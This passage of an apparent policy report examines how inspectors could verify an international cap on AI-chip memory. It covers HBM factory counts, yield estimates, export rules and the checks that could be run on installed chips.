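A stack made before an agreement could sit in a warehouse that inspectors never find. New stacks should be easier to track, because they come from a few factories whose owners already count them. The third premise of the case for a memory cap, that inspectors can count memory more easily than FLOP, is therefore most likely to hold at the factory.

### From wafer to finished stack

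An HBM stack starts as a 300 mm DRAM wafer carrying several hundred dies. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the machines that turn it into HBM. Etchers cut narrow holes deep into each die, and other tools fill them to form the through-silicon vias. The factory then attaches the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds down its back, and etches it again to expose the ends of the vias. By then the silicon is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*.

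In SK Hynix's account of its process, which ServeTheHome summarises, the factory next cuts the wafer into dies, stacks the good ones on a base die and bonds them together. After a final test, it ships the stack to a packaging site, where another company usually mounts it beside a processor.

| Step | What an inspector could count | Who has the number |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafer | Wafers started each month | The memory maker |
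| Vias | Wafers that pass through the via tools | The memory maker |
| Thinning | Thinned wafers | The memory maker |
| Dicing and test | Dies that work and dies that fail | The memory maker |
| Stacking and bonding | Base dies used, one for each stack | The memory maker and any outside supplier of base dies |
| Final test | Stacks that work and stacks that fail | The memory maker |
| Shipment | Stacks sent and stacks received | The memory maker, the carrier and the packaging company |

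An inspector could first tell most HBM wafers from ordinary memory at the via step. This step is also the main bottleneck when a factory converts ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, so the industry states HBM capacity as the number of wafers its via tools can process. That number excludes wafers for the top die of each stack, which needs no vias because nothing sits above it. In a stack of eight dies, one therefore comes from an uncounted wafer.

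Counting base dies is a simpler check. If a company used 1.2 million base dies in a month and declared 1 million working stacks, it would have to show inspectors 200,000 failed stacks.

Inspectors could also compare the steps with each other, because the dies have to go somewhere:

Good dies after dicing = dies in working stacks + dies in failed stacks + dies in storage

Suppose a factory reports 10 million good dies, 1 million working stacks of eight and 150,000 failed ones. The stacks account for 9.2 million dies, so 800,000 should be in storage. If inspectors find only 200,000, the missing 600,000 would be enough for 75,000 stacks. To hide production, a company would have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

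Manufacturers can already keep records that trace every die in a memory stack back to its wafer lot, Aftkhar Aslam told Semiconductor Engineering. His company, yieldWerx, sells chip factories software that does this. An inspector could pick a stack from an AI chip and ask for the history of its dies. A stack from a secret production line would have either no history or the same history as another stack.

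### Three companies and their plants

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 97% of the world's HBM by wafer production. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates of their shares of HBM revenue. The last column shows their shares of total DRAM revenue, from 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

| Company | HBM, first quarter of 2026 | HBM, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 |
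|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |
| Together | 100% | 101% | 87.1% |

The HBM market is more concentrated than the DRAM market as a whole. But Samsung gained 12 percentage points of market share in a single quarter, so a treaty body could not work out one company's output from another's by assuming constant shares.

The main plants are in South Korea, though new ones are opening elsewhere:

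- Samsung makes DRAM in Pyeongtaek. TrendForce reports that one plant there should reach 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, that a second is adding 60,000, and that a third should open in late 2027. Samsung assembles its HBM stacks in South Chungcheong province.
- SK Hynix produces HBM in Gyeonggi and North Chungcheong provinces. It is also spending $3.87 billion on a packaging plant in Indiana, which should open in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026).
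- Micron has been expanding HBM production in Taiwan and is building a $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore, which should start production around 2027.

Inspectors might therefore need regular access to about a dozen sites. Those in Taiwan could be the most diplomatically awkward, because China claims the island and would be a party to the treaty.

Processors come from even fewer places. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and most AI chips use a single family of manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants support. An inspector could start counting H100-equivalents at those plants, so the concentration of production gives memory no clear advantage.

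Counting both stacks and chips would be better than counting only one of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would need about 47 million stacks at eight per chip. If the memory makers delivered 52 million stacks for those chips, Nvidia and its packaging companies would have to account for the other 5 million. The draft treaty's notes also suggest monitoring HBM production, processor production, packaging and testing together.

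### The machines that stack the dies

Most HBM factories join the dies with thermocompression bonders, which press each die onto the stack and heat it until solder bumps connect the two. SK Hynix instead melts the solder for a whole batch of stacks at once, though it also buys bonders. The South Korean company Hanmi has 90% of the market for the bonders used in HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025).

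A dispute in 2025 showed how much a memory maker can depend on its toolmaker. SK Hynix placed a large order with Hanwha, a rival of its toolmaker Hanmi, allegedly at a higher price. Hanmi responded by withdrawing its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judge that within months, if not weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi. A treaty body could use this dependence, because a company that services a machine knows where it is and roughly how heavily it is used.

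Hybrid bonders, which join copper pads without solder, will probably replace many of these machines for taller stacks. The Dutch company Besi and the American company Applied Materials make bonders that place one die at a time, and the Austrian company EV Group makes bonders that join whole wafers. *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (권, 2026) reports that the Korean companies Hanmi, Hanwha and Samsung's subsidiary SEMES are developing their own, and that ASML may be too. Memory makers were expected to need hybrid bonders for HBM4, but a standards body raised the permitted stack height, so they can use solder for another generation.

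The number of bonders is a poor measure of the number of stacks produced. Besi rates its hybrid bonders at close to 2,000 dies an hour. One machine running half the time could place about 8.8 million dies a year, enough for 550,000 stacks of 16 dies if every bond worked. Real output would be lower, since memory makers are still struggling with hybrid bonding, but even a few undeclared machines could add significantly to the supply of stacks.

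Export controls create a record of some tools in the process but not others. The table mostly follows Epoch AI's list of the tools China needs for hybrid bonding, most of which are also useful for HBM.

| Tool | Main makers | Under export control? |
|---|---|---|
| Via etchers | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Tools that fill the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
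| Grinders | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Dicing tools | Disco, Panasonic and others | No |
| Thermocompression bonders | Hanmi, Hanwha, ASMPT | Unclear |
| Hybrid bonders for single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Hybrid bonders for whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Tools that check alignment and defects | KLA, Onto, Camtek | No |

The US rule of December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) controls via etchers that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with less than 2% variation. At that speed, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. The rule also covers the etchers that expose the vias after grinding.

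Hanmi supplied thermocompression bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to an industry report cited by TrendForce (2025). TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) describes a later, unconfirmed report that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop supplying them.

China is also buying and building hybrid bonders. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the country's largest chip equipment makers are buying their way into the technology. A treaty that relied on foreign suppliers to report their sales would miss more and more of China's tools.

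### Estimating output from wafers

Without access to a factory, an analyst can still estimate its output:

Working stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work / dies per stack × share of stacks that work

SK Hynix is a useful example because TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) puts its via capacity at 150,000, presumably in wafers a month. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die, which holds 2 GB, covers 100 square millimetres. About 640 such dies fit on a wafer once the incomplete ones at the edge are left out. If SK Hynix used its full capacity for stacks of eight, the upper limit would be:

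150,000 × 640 / 8 = 12 million stacks a month

The rest depends on yield:

| Dies that work | Stacks that work | Overall yield | Million stacks a month | Million GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 83% | 9.9 | 159 |
| 80% | 88% | 70% | 8.4 | 135 |
| 70% | 85% | 60% | 7.1 | 114 |
| 35% | 70% | 25% | 2.9 | 47 |

The second row matches the overall yield of about 70% that Reuters's sources gave for SK Hynix, and the last matches SemiAnalysis's model of CXMT. SK Hynix now makes mostly newer memory with different dies and taller stacks, so these figures are not forecasts of its output.

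If an analyst knows the exact number of wafers but only that the yield is between 60% and 80%, the output could be anywhere from 7.2 to 9.6 million stacks a month. Over a year, the difference is 29 million stacks, enough for 3.6 million AI chips with eight stacks each. That is 61% of the number of chips Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors in bond yield when stacks are taller. Under a simplified rule from Patel and colleagues, the yield of a stack is the yield of one bond raised to the power of the number of layers. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work. If 98% succeed, the figures would be 85% and 78%. An error of one percentage point in the bond yield therefore changes the estimated output by about 8% for eight layers and 13% for twelve.

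Analysts do not know the number of wafers exactly either. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reports that in 2024 TrendForce forecast Micron's capacity at around 20,000 HBM wafers a month, about half of what the industry had expected. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's via capacity to match Micron's by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis, which published their article, later estimated that CXMT was using only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Some of the difference may be capacity that CXMT had installed but was not using, which an outsider could easily mistake for production.

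The delay between wafer and finished chip adds a further error. If the delay is five months, which is Epoch AI's figure, and the factory starts 4% more wafers each month, an analyst who estimates this month's chip output from this month's wafer starts will overestimate it by 22%.

Even the unit can cause confusion. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each at a 70% packaging yield. That calculation works only if the 7 million are stacks. Seven million dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips. A treaty would have to specify whether declarations count dies or stacks.

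Sales figures offer a separate check. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, broken down by region of production, to estimate third-quarter 2026 HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). These national statistics are more useful here than the broader international customs categories.

Converting dollars into gigabytes requires a price, though. Samsung's sales would amount to 580 million GB at $15 per GB, or 435 million GB at $20. The weight of the exports is not enough to determine that price. Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's in September, but according to the article, this does not mean Samsung charged four times as much for its HBM.

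An outsider with all these figures could probably catch a company that declared only half its real output, but would probably miss one that hid 10%, because honest estimates differ by more than 10%.

Inspectors inside the factory could count working stacks after the final test, so they would not need to know the yield. They would still have to check the scrap, because a factory with an 80% yield could declare 70% and claim that the missing stacks had failed. In the example above, this would hide 1.2 million stacks a month. Inspectors could insist on seeing every failed stack before the company destroyed it. Dies that fail before stacking are more numerous and harder to count, so inspectors would probably have to rely on test records and spot checks for those.

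### The US rule on missing stacks

One US export rule already requires companies to account for HBM stacks in roughly this way. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies send some of the less advanced HBM to packaging sites in China and certain other countries without a licence. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of allied countries. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly rather than through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site.

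A packaging site whose owner is American or from a listed friendly country only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must send the finished packages back to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent out.

If the two numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter may not pass on the packages or send more HBM to the same designer or site until it has resolved the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the case to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 60 days. The report must include the quantities sent and returned, the names of the companies involved, the intended use and the steps taken to explain the discrepancy. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year, according to the Federal Register.

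This is a useful model for a treaty, but it has probably rarely been used. The exception's density limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre keeps a stack of 110 square millimetres below 363 GB/s, slower than the old HBM2E in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

A 1% margin would also be generous for a large flow of memory. The 47 million stacks in Nvidia's expected 2026 sales give:

- 1% of 47.2 million stacks = 472,000 stacks
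- 472,000 / 8 = 59,000 Nvidia chips

By Epoch AI's figures, 59,000 of Nvidia's average chips for the year have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s. If the missing stacks went to Huawei, they would equip 118,000 of the small Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each. That is about half the number Epoch AI thinks Huawei can build with Chinese HBM in 2026.

A packaging site could also lose 0.9% of every shipment for years without triggering the rule. A treaty could prevent this by limiting cumulative losses in stacks as well as by percentage. A limit of 10,000 missing stacks a year across Nvidia's supply would be about 0.02% of the flow. This might be achievable because stacks are separate objects that cost hundreds of dollars or more, and neither the seller nor the buyer wants to lose any.

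The US exception compares the stacks sent out with the stacks in finished packages, with no allowance for stacks lost in failed packages. A site that ruined 5% of its packages would exceed the 1% margin every time and have to explain why. A treaty should require the site to return failed packages too, so that inspectors can count the stacks in them.

### Chinese factories and secret production lines

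A count at three companies would miss Chinese production, which is small but growing as CXMT expands. It would also miss smaller manufacturers such as XMC, which has bought equipment to process around 3,000 HBM wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. With 640 dies per wafer, eight dies per stack and a 25% overall yield, that capacity would produce 720,000 stacks a year, enough for 90,000 chips with eight stacks each.

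If China joined the treaty, inspectors would have access to its declared factories, and only secret ones would be a problem. A DRAM factory would be hard to hide because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialised machines. A secret stacking line would be smaller, but it would still need a supply of DRAM dies. XMC itself would probably have to get them from a company like CXMT. Inspectors could therefore focus on the DRAM factories and track every wafer with vias until its dies were in finished stacks. If China stayed outside the treaty or refused inspections, other countries would again have to estimate its output from wafers and yields.

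### Lines that switch between HBM and ordinary memory

S&P Global (2026) notes that the same production lines make HBM and standard DRAM. SK Hynix planned to raise its total DRAM production to about 600,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025). That is four times its via capacity in late 2025, so it could turn many ordinary wafers into HBM if it bought more via tools.

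When problems with HBM4 delayed SK Hynix's approval by a customer in 2026, the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory. Companies can also have a financial reason to switch. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that HBM had become less profitable than some ordinary memory modules, because yearly contracts kept HBM prices from rising as fast.

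Switching production between ordinary memory and HBM would not distort a count of finished stacks, because ordinary memory never reaches the stacking line. It would matter more if a party left the treaty. A company that cut its HBM production to comply with a cap could keep its via tools idle and restart them within months. Inspectors could seal idle tools, or the treaty could limit via capacity as well as output. Limiting capacity would give more warning, because a party would have to buy and install new tools before it could expand.

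### Bonders with other uses

Companies also use bonders for products other than HBM. AMD and Intel sell processors whose dies are joined by hybrid bonding, and Hanmi shipped its first bonder for packaging AI processors in September 2026. A country with many bonders might be making server processors, so the number of machines cannot prove a violation.

A register of bonders would still help inspectors decide where to look. If a toolmaker reported selling 50 bonders to a company that had declared only 30, inspectors could ask to see the other 20. The company might have a good explanation, which inspectors could check in one visit.

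### Trade secrets

Memory makers keep their yields secret because customers and competitors could use them to work out costs. They also keep the layout of the vias secret, and Patel and colleagues describe it as one of the main ways in which manufacturers' products differ. Samsung would be unlikely to welcome inspectors who might pass such details to CXMT.

Inspectors don't need most of this information to count finished stacks. They could stay at the final test and the loading dock, away from the machines, and the treaty body could publish only national totals. Some of the other numbers are less secret than they seem, since TrendForce sells quarterly estimates of each company's output and via capacity in its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026).

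Checking the scrap is harder to do while keeping yields secret, because anyone who knows how many stacks worked and how many failed can calculate the yield. The companies would have to trust that number to a small group of inspectors, perhaps from countries without a memory industry. If they refused, the treaty body could still count the stacks shipped openly, but it could not rule out that some of the stacks reported as failed had been shipped secretly.

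## Checking installed memory, compared with counting FLOP

After packaging companies attach the memory stacks to processors, the finished chips go to data centres, and factory records no longer show where the memory is. To enforce a cap on holdings, inspectors would have to check the installed chips. Whether that is easier than counting FLOP depends on what "counting FLOP" means.

### Three meanings of "counting FLOP"

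The phrase can refer to three quantities, which differ a lot in how easy they are to check. For a data centre with 1,000 H100s, they are:

- The rated speed of one chip: 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.
- The total rated speed of the data centre: about 10^18 operations per second.
- The operations used in a training run: at 40% of their rated speed, the 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits training.

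The first two quantities describe hardware, and so does memory capacity, which is 80 GB for each chip and 80,000 GB for the data centre. The third quantity describes what the operator did with the hardware. The data centre would still have 80,000 GB if its chips had spent those 29 days answering users' questions instead of training.

The fair comparison is therefore between installed memory, in gigabytes, and rated speed, in H100-equivalents. Rated speed also limits how much training the chips can do in a given time. The 1,000 chips cannot perform more than about 3 × 10^25 16-bit operations in a year. Memory capacity sets no such limit, because training does not use it up.

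### Identifying the chip

The simplest way to check a chip's memory is to identify the chip and look up its capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a possible inspection in which the owner submits a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks, and inspectors compare a random sample of the chips with the list.

However, labels can be false. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The real servers had allegedly already left for China when inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to check the labels for signs of tampering.

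A stronger check is attestation, in which a working chip proves its identity cryptographically. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each of its data-centre chips, along with a certificate that the chip is genuine. The chip can produce a signed report that identifies its firmware and driver. An inspector who trusts Nvidia can look up how much memory that model of chip has. But an American inspector would have little reason to trust Huawei's signature on a Huawei chip, and a Chinese inspector might distrust Nvidia's.

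The model name also has to be exact. Huawei's Ascend 950DT comes with either 96 or 144 GB, and a workshop might be able to add memory to a gaming card without changing its serial number. Software can display the capacity, but the operator controls that software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of a server can reset or forge the counters on its AI chips.

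### X-rays and teardowns

Physical inspection does not depend on the operator's software. An X-ray can show how many stacks a package contains and, if it is sharp enough, how many dies are in each stack. A laboratory may have to take a few packages apart to find out how much each die holds. The H100's 80 GB consists of five stacks of eight 2 GB dies. A package with the same layout but 3 GB dies would have 120 GB.

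Inspectors could examine only a sample this closely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one in every 1,000 new AI chips, including detailed imaging, to catch chips that someone altered during production. The chance of catching at least one is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of chips that inspectors examine and n is the number of altered chips. Suppose a party secretly made some of its chips with 160 GB instead of the declared 80 GB, and that the laboratory always recognised an altered chip:

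| Altered chips | Hidden memory (GB) | Detection if inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Detection if they examine 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 240,000 | 95% | nearly 100% |

Examining one chip in 1,000 would probably be enough to check a national total of many millions of gigabytes. But it would often miss 8,000 GB, more than six times the 1,280 GB at which MIRI's revised wording requires monitoring.

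### Filling the memory and timing the answers

Inspectors could also test memory remotely by having the chip store data and then checking that the data is still there. Cryptographers call a formal version of this a proof of space. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) describes its two phases. First, the verifier sends a short message, from which the device generates and stores a large amount of data. Later, the verifier asks questions that require this data. The device has to answer quickly, because with more time it could delete the data and regenerate it from the short message when needed.

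Monfared and colleagues tested a related method on an H100. They filled 60 GB of its memory with random data and sent it challenges that required reading unpredictable parts of the data. When they moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, which made the move easy to detect. The method also detected a large language model that left too little room in the chip's memory for all the test data. The challenges used little power because they came at random times up to two minutes apart.

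The researchers did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They also made the comparison with ordinary server memory. A cheater who instead kept the data on a neighbouring AI chip, connected by a faster link, would probably cause a smaller delay.

The test establishes only a minimum, which is the bigger problem for a memory cap. An H100 that passes has at least 60 GB of fast memory, but a chip with 160 GB would also pass. A party that wanted to evade a cap would declare less memory than it has, and this test cannot detect that.

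The test would be more useful when a party has a reason to declare too much. Under a proportional cap, for example, a party might declare broken chips or replicas to get a larger allowance, but these would fail the test. Inspectors could also use the test to take memory out of service. An H100 holding 60 GB of test data has only 20 GB left for a model. This would let a party comply with a lower cap without destroying chips, but if it left the treaty, it could delete the data and recover the memory almost immediately.

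Related methods have similar limits:

- A proof of erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory, which could help inspectors confirm that an operator has deleted a model. Ordinary proofs of space are poorly suited to this. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that they need more memory than the amount they prove, so a large share could still hold old data.
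- Erasure protocols usually assume that the device gets no outside help. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes an earlier proposal to enforce this by jamming nearby devices. In a data centre, inspectors would probably have to disconnect the chip from its neighbours.
- Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, used a timed checksum to prove that an Nvidia A100 was running unmodified code. Their method requires the verifier to know the chip's exact model, clock speed and memory architecture in advance, so it could not reveal the memory of an unfamiliar chip.

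### Laboratory tests under the January 2026 rule

The United States already requires independent testing of memory in one case. Under the January 2026 policy on AI chip sales to China, an exporter that wants case-by-case review must have a laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory chooses a representative sample of the chips and confirms that four figures are at or below those in the licence application:

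- total processing performance (TPP)
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- co-packaged DRAM capacity

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

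The phrase "at or below" suits a treaty because it requires evidence of a maximum. Such evidence is easier to get for capacity than for the other three figures. A laboratory can take a package apart and count its memory dies, but a speed test shows only how fast the chip ran with the laboratory's settings. A chip's maximum bandwidth or arithmetic speed can be higher than declared.

The bureau does not say how many chips the laboratory must test or how it must test them. Its rule also covers only the moment of export, so nobody has to check whether the buyer later changes the firmware or removes the memory. A treaty could use the same four measurements, but China would be very unlikely to accept the results if every laboratory had to be American. Each side could instead test a sample of the other's chips in a jointly run laboratory.

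### Measuring the operations in a training run

Nobody can yet reliably measure the operations in a training run if the operator wants to hide them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now, and a registry of chips could follow soon. On-chip FLOP meters still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips would have them. The H100 already has operation counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner.

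Inspectors could instead account for the time of every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a system in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run. Inspectors would check the records by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They would need the chips' rated speeds to convert chip-hours into operations. The review also suggests that future security hardware could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the declared work. That would help inspectors check how a chip is used, but it requires access to the data in the memory, whereas a memory cap requires only the memory's size.

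A third option is to measure the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 NVL and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the patterns of current when the chip was idle, reading prompts or writing answers, and raised an alarm when the current didn't match any of these. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when the training was disguised. It also detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

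This result is promising, but the experiment used only one chip and a model of just 168 million weights. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also sabotage the system by training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made the program miss all of one kind of disguised training, without causing any false alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

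Even a perfect check of installed memory would detect prohibited training without counting its operations, so inspectors would still have to estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

### Five questions about an H100

The table compares the three quantities for an H100 whose owner might be dishonest.

| Question | Memory capacity | Rated arithmetic speed | Operations in a training run |
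|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chip type reveal it? | Yes, 80 GB | Yes, a TPP of 15,824 | No |
| Does it depend on the number format? | No | Yes, but TPP corrects for this | Yes |
| Can firmware change it? | Firmware can hide memory but cannot add any | Firmware can change the clock speed, but not the rating for the chip type | Firmware can falsify the counters |
| Can inspectors measure it without seeing the workload? | Yes | Yes | Only roughly, from power use and chip-hours |
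| Can the owner hide it? | Yes, by hiding the chip | Yes, by hiding the chip | Yes, even on a chip that inspectors know about |

Memory has a small advantage over rated speed on the second and third questions. TPP's correction for number format does not work for every chip. The B300's TPP is 36,000 if a treaty uses its 8-bit speed and 54,000 if it uses its 4-bit speed, so the parties would have to agree on a format. The chip's memory capacity is 288 GB either way, although the number of weights that fit depends on how many bits each weight uses.

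On the other questions, memory capacity and rated speed do equally well. Suppose inspectors find 600 H100s and 400 H20s in a data centre. From that one inventory, they can calculate both its total memory, 86,400 GB, and its total rated speed, which equals that of 660 H100s. Capping memory instead of rated speed would therefore save them no work. For chips that inspectors can identify, the third premise of the case for a memory cap is true only if "FLOP" means the operations in a training run.

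### Custom chips and loose parts

Checking memory has a larger advantage over counting FLOP when inspectors do not recognise the chip. Suppose they find an undocumented processor with four HBM stacks. If a laboratory finds that each stack has eight dies of 3 GB, inspectors can calculate that the chip has 96 GB without relying on its owner's word.

Arithmetic speed is harder to establish. The laboratory would need to know how many arithmetic units the processor has, how many operations each performs per clock cycle and how fast the clock can run. It could run a test program, but the program might need the manufacturer's own software to reach full speed, and the manufacturer could make that software slow.

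This advantage is smaller for some designs. SRAM is part of the processor die, so measuring it means studying the processor itself. DRAM bonded directly to the processor would probably also be harder to examine than separate stacks. A treaty could also avoid most unfamiliar chips by allowing only approved models in declared data centres, so that inspectors would know both the memory and the speed of every permitted chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes checking for approved models in its description of on-site inspections.

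Another advantage of a memory cap is that it applies to stacks before they are attached to processors. A loose 24 GB stack adds 24 GB to a party's total but nothing to its H100-equivalents, so a party could stockpile stacks without using up any of its allowance under an arithmetic cap. A memory cap would still let a party stockpile processors without memory, so inspectors looking for a party that was preparing to leave the treaty would want to count both stacks and processors.

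### Finding and tracking the chips

All these checks require inspectors to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues argue that remote checks cannot replace finding the chips, since an owner could refuse to install the necessary firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden hardware is the part of enforcement that would fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. They cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total.

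Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Counting gigabytes instead of FLOP would not make these chips easier to find. At 80 GB each, they would hold about 80 million GB, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese HBM factories in 2026.

Inspectors have several ways to track chips they already know about. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by a registry and random inspections. They would probably exempt gaming cards, which would leave much fast memory outside a cap. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal from a server at a known place. It works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in a warehouse.

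Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this should not disrupt them much. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the AI chips each year. Avellar and Grunewald would use the chips to check serial numbers and look for replicas, but a treaty body could X-ray the chips' memory at the same time.

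The 2026 surveys contain little about memory. Koopmanschap and Barten mention HBM only because so few companies make it. Ansari discusses memory activity as a clue to what a chip is doing, but none of the 20 mechanisms measures memory capacity. This makes sense for treaties that limit arithmetic, because a chip no longer matters under them once its processor is destroyed. Under a memory cap, a registry would also have to track memory stacks salvaged from one chip for use in another.
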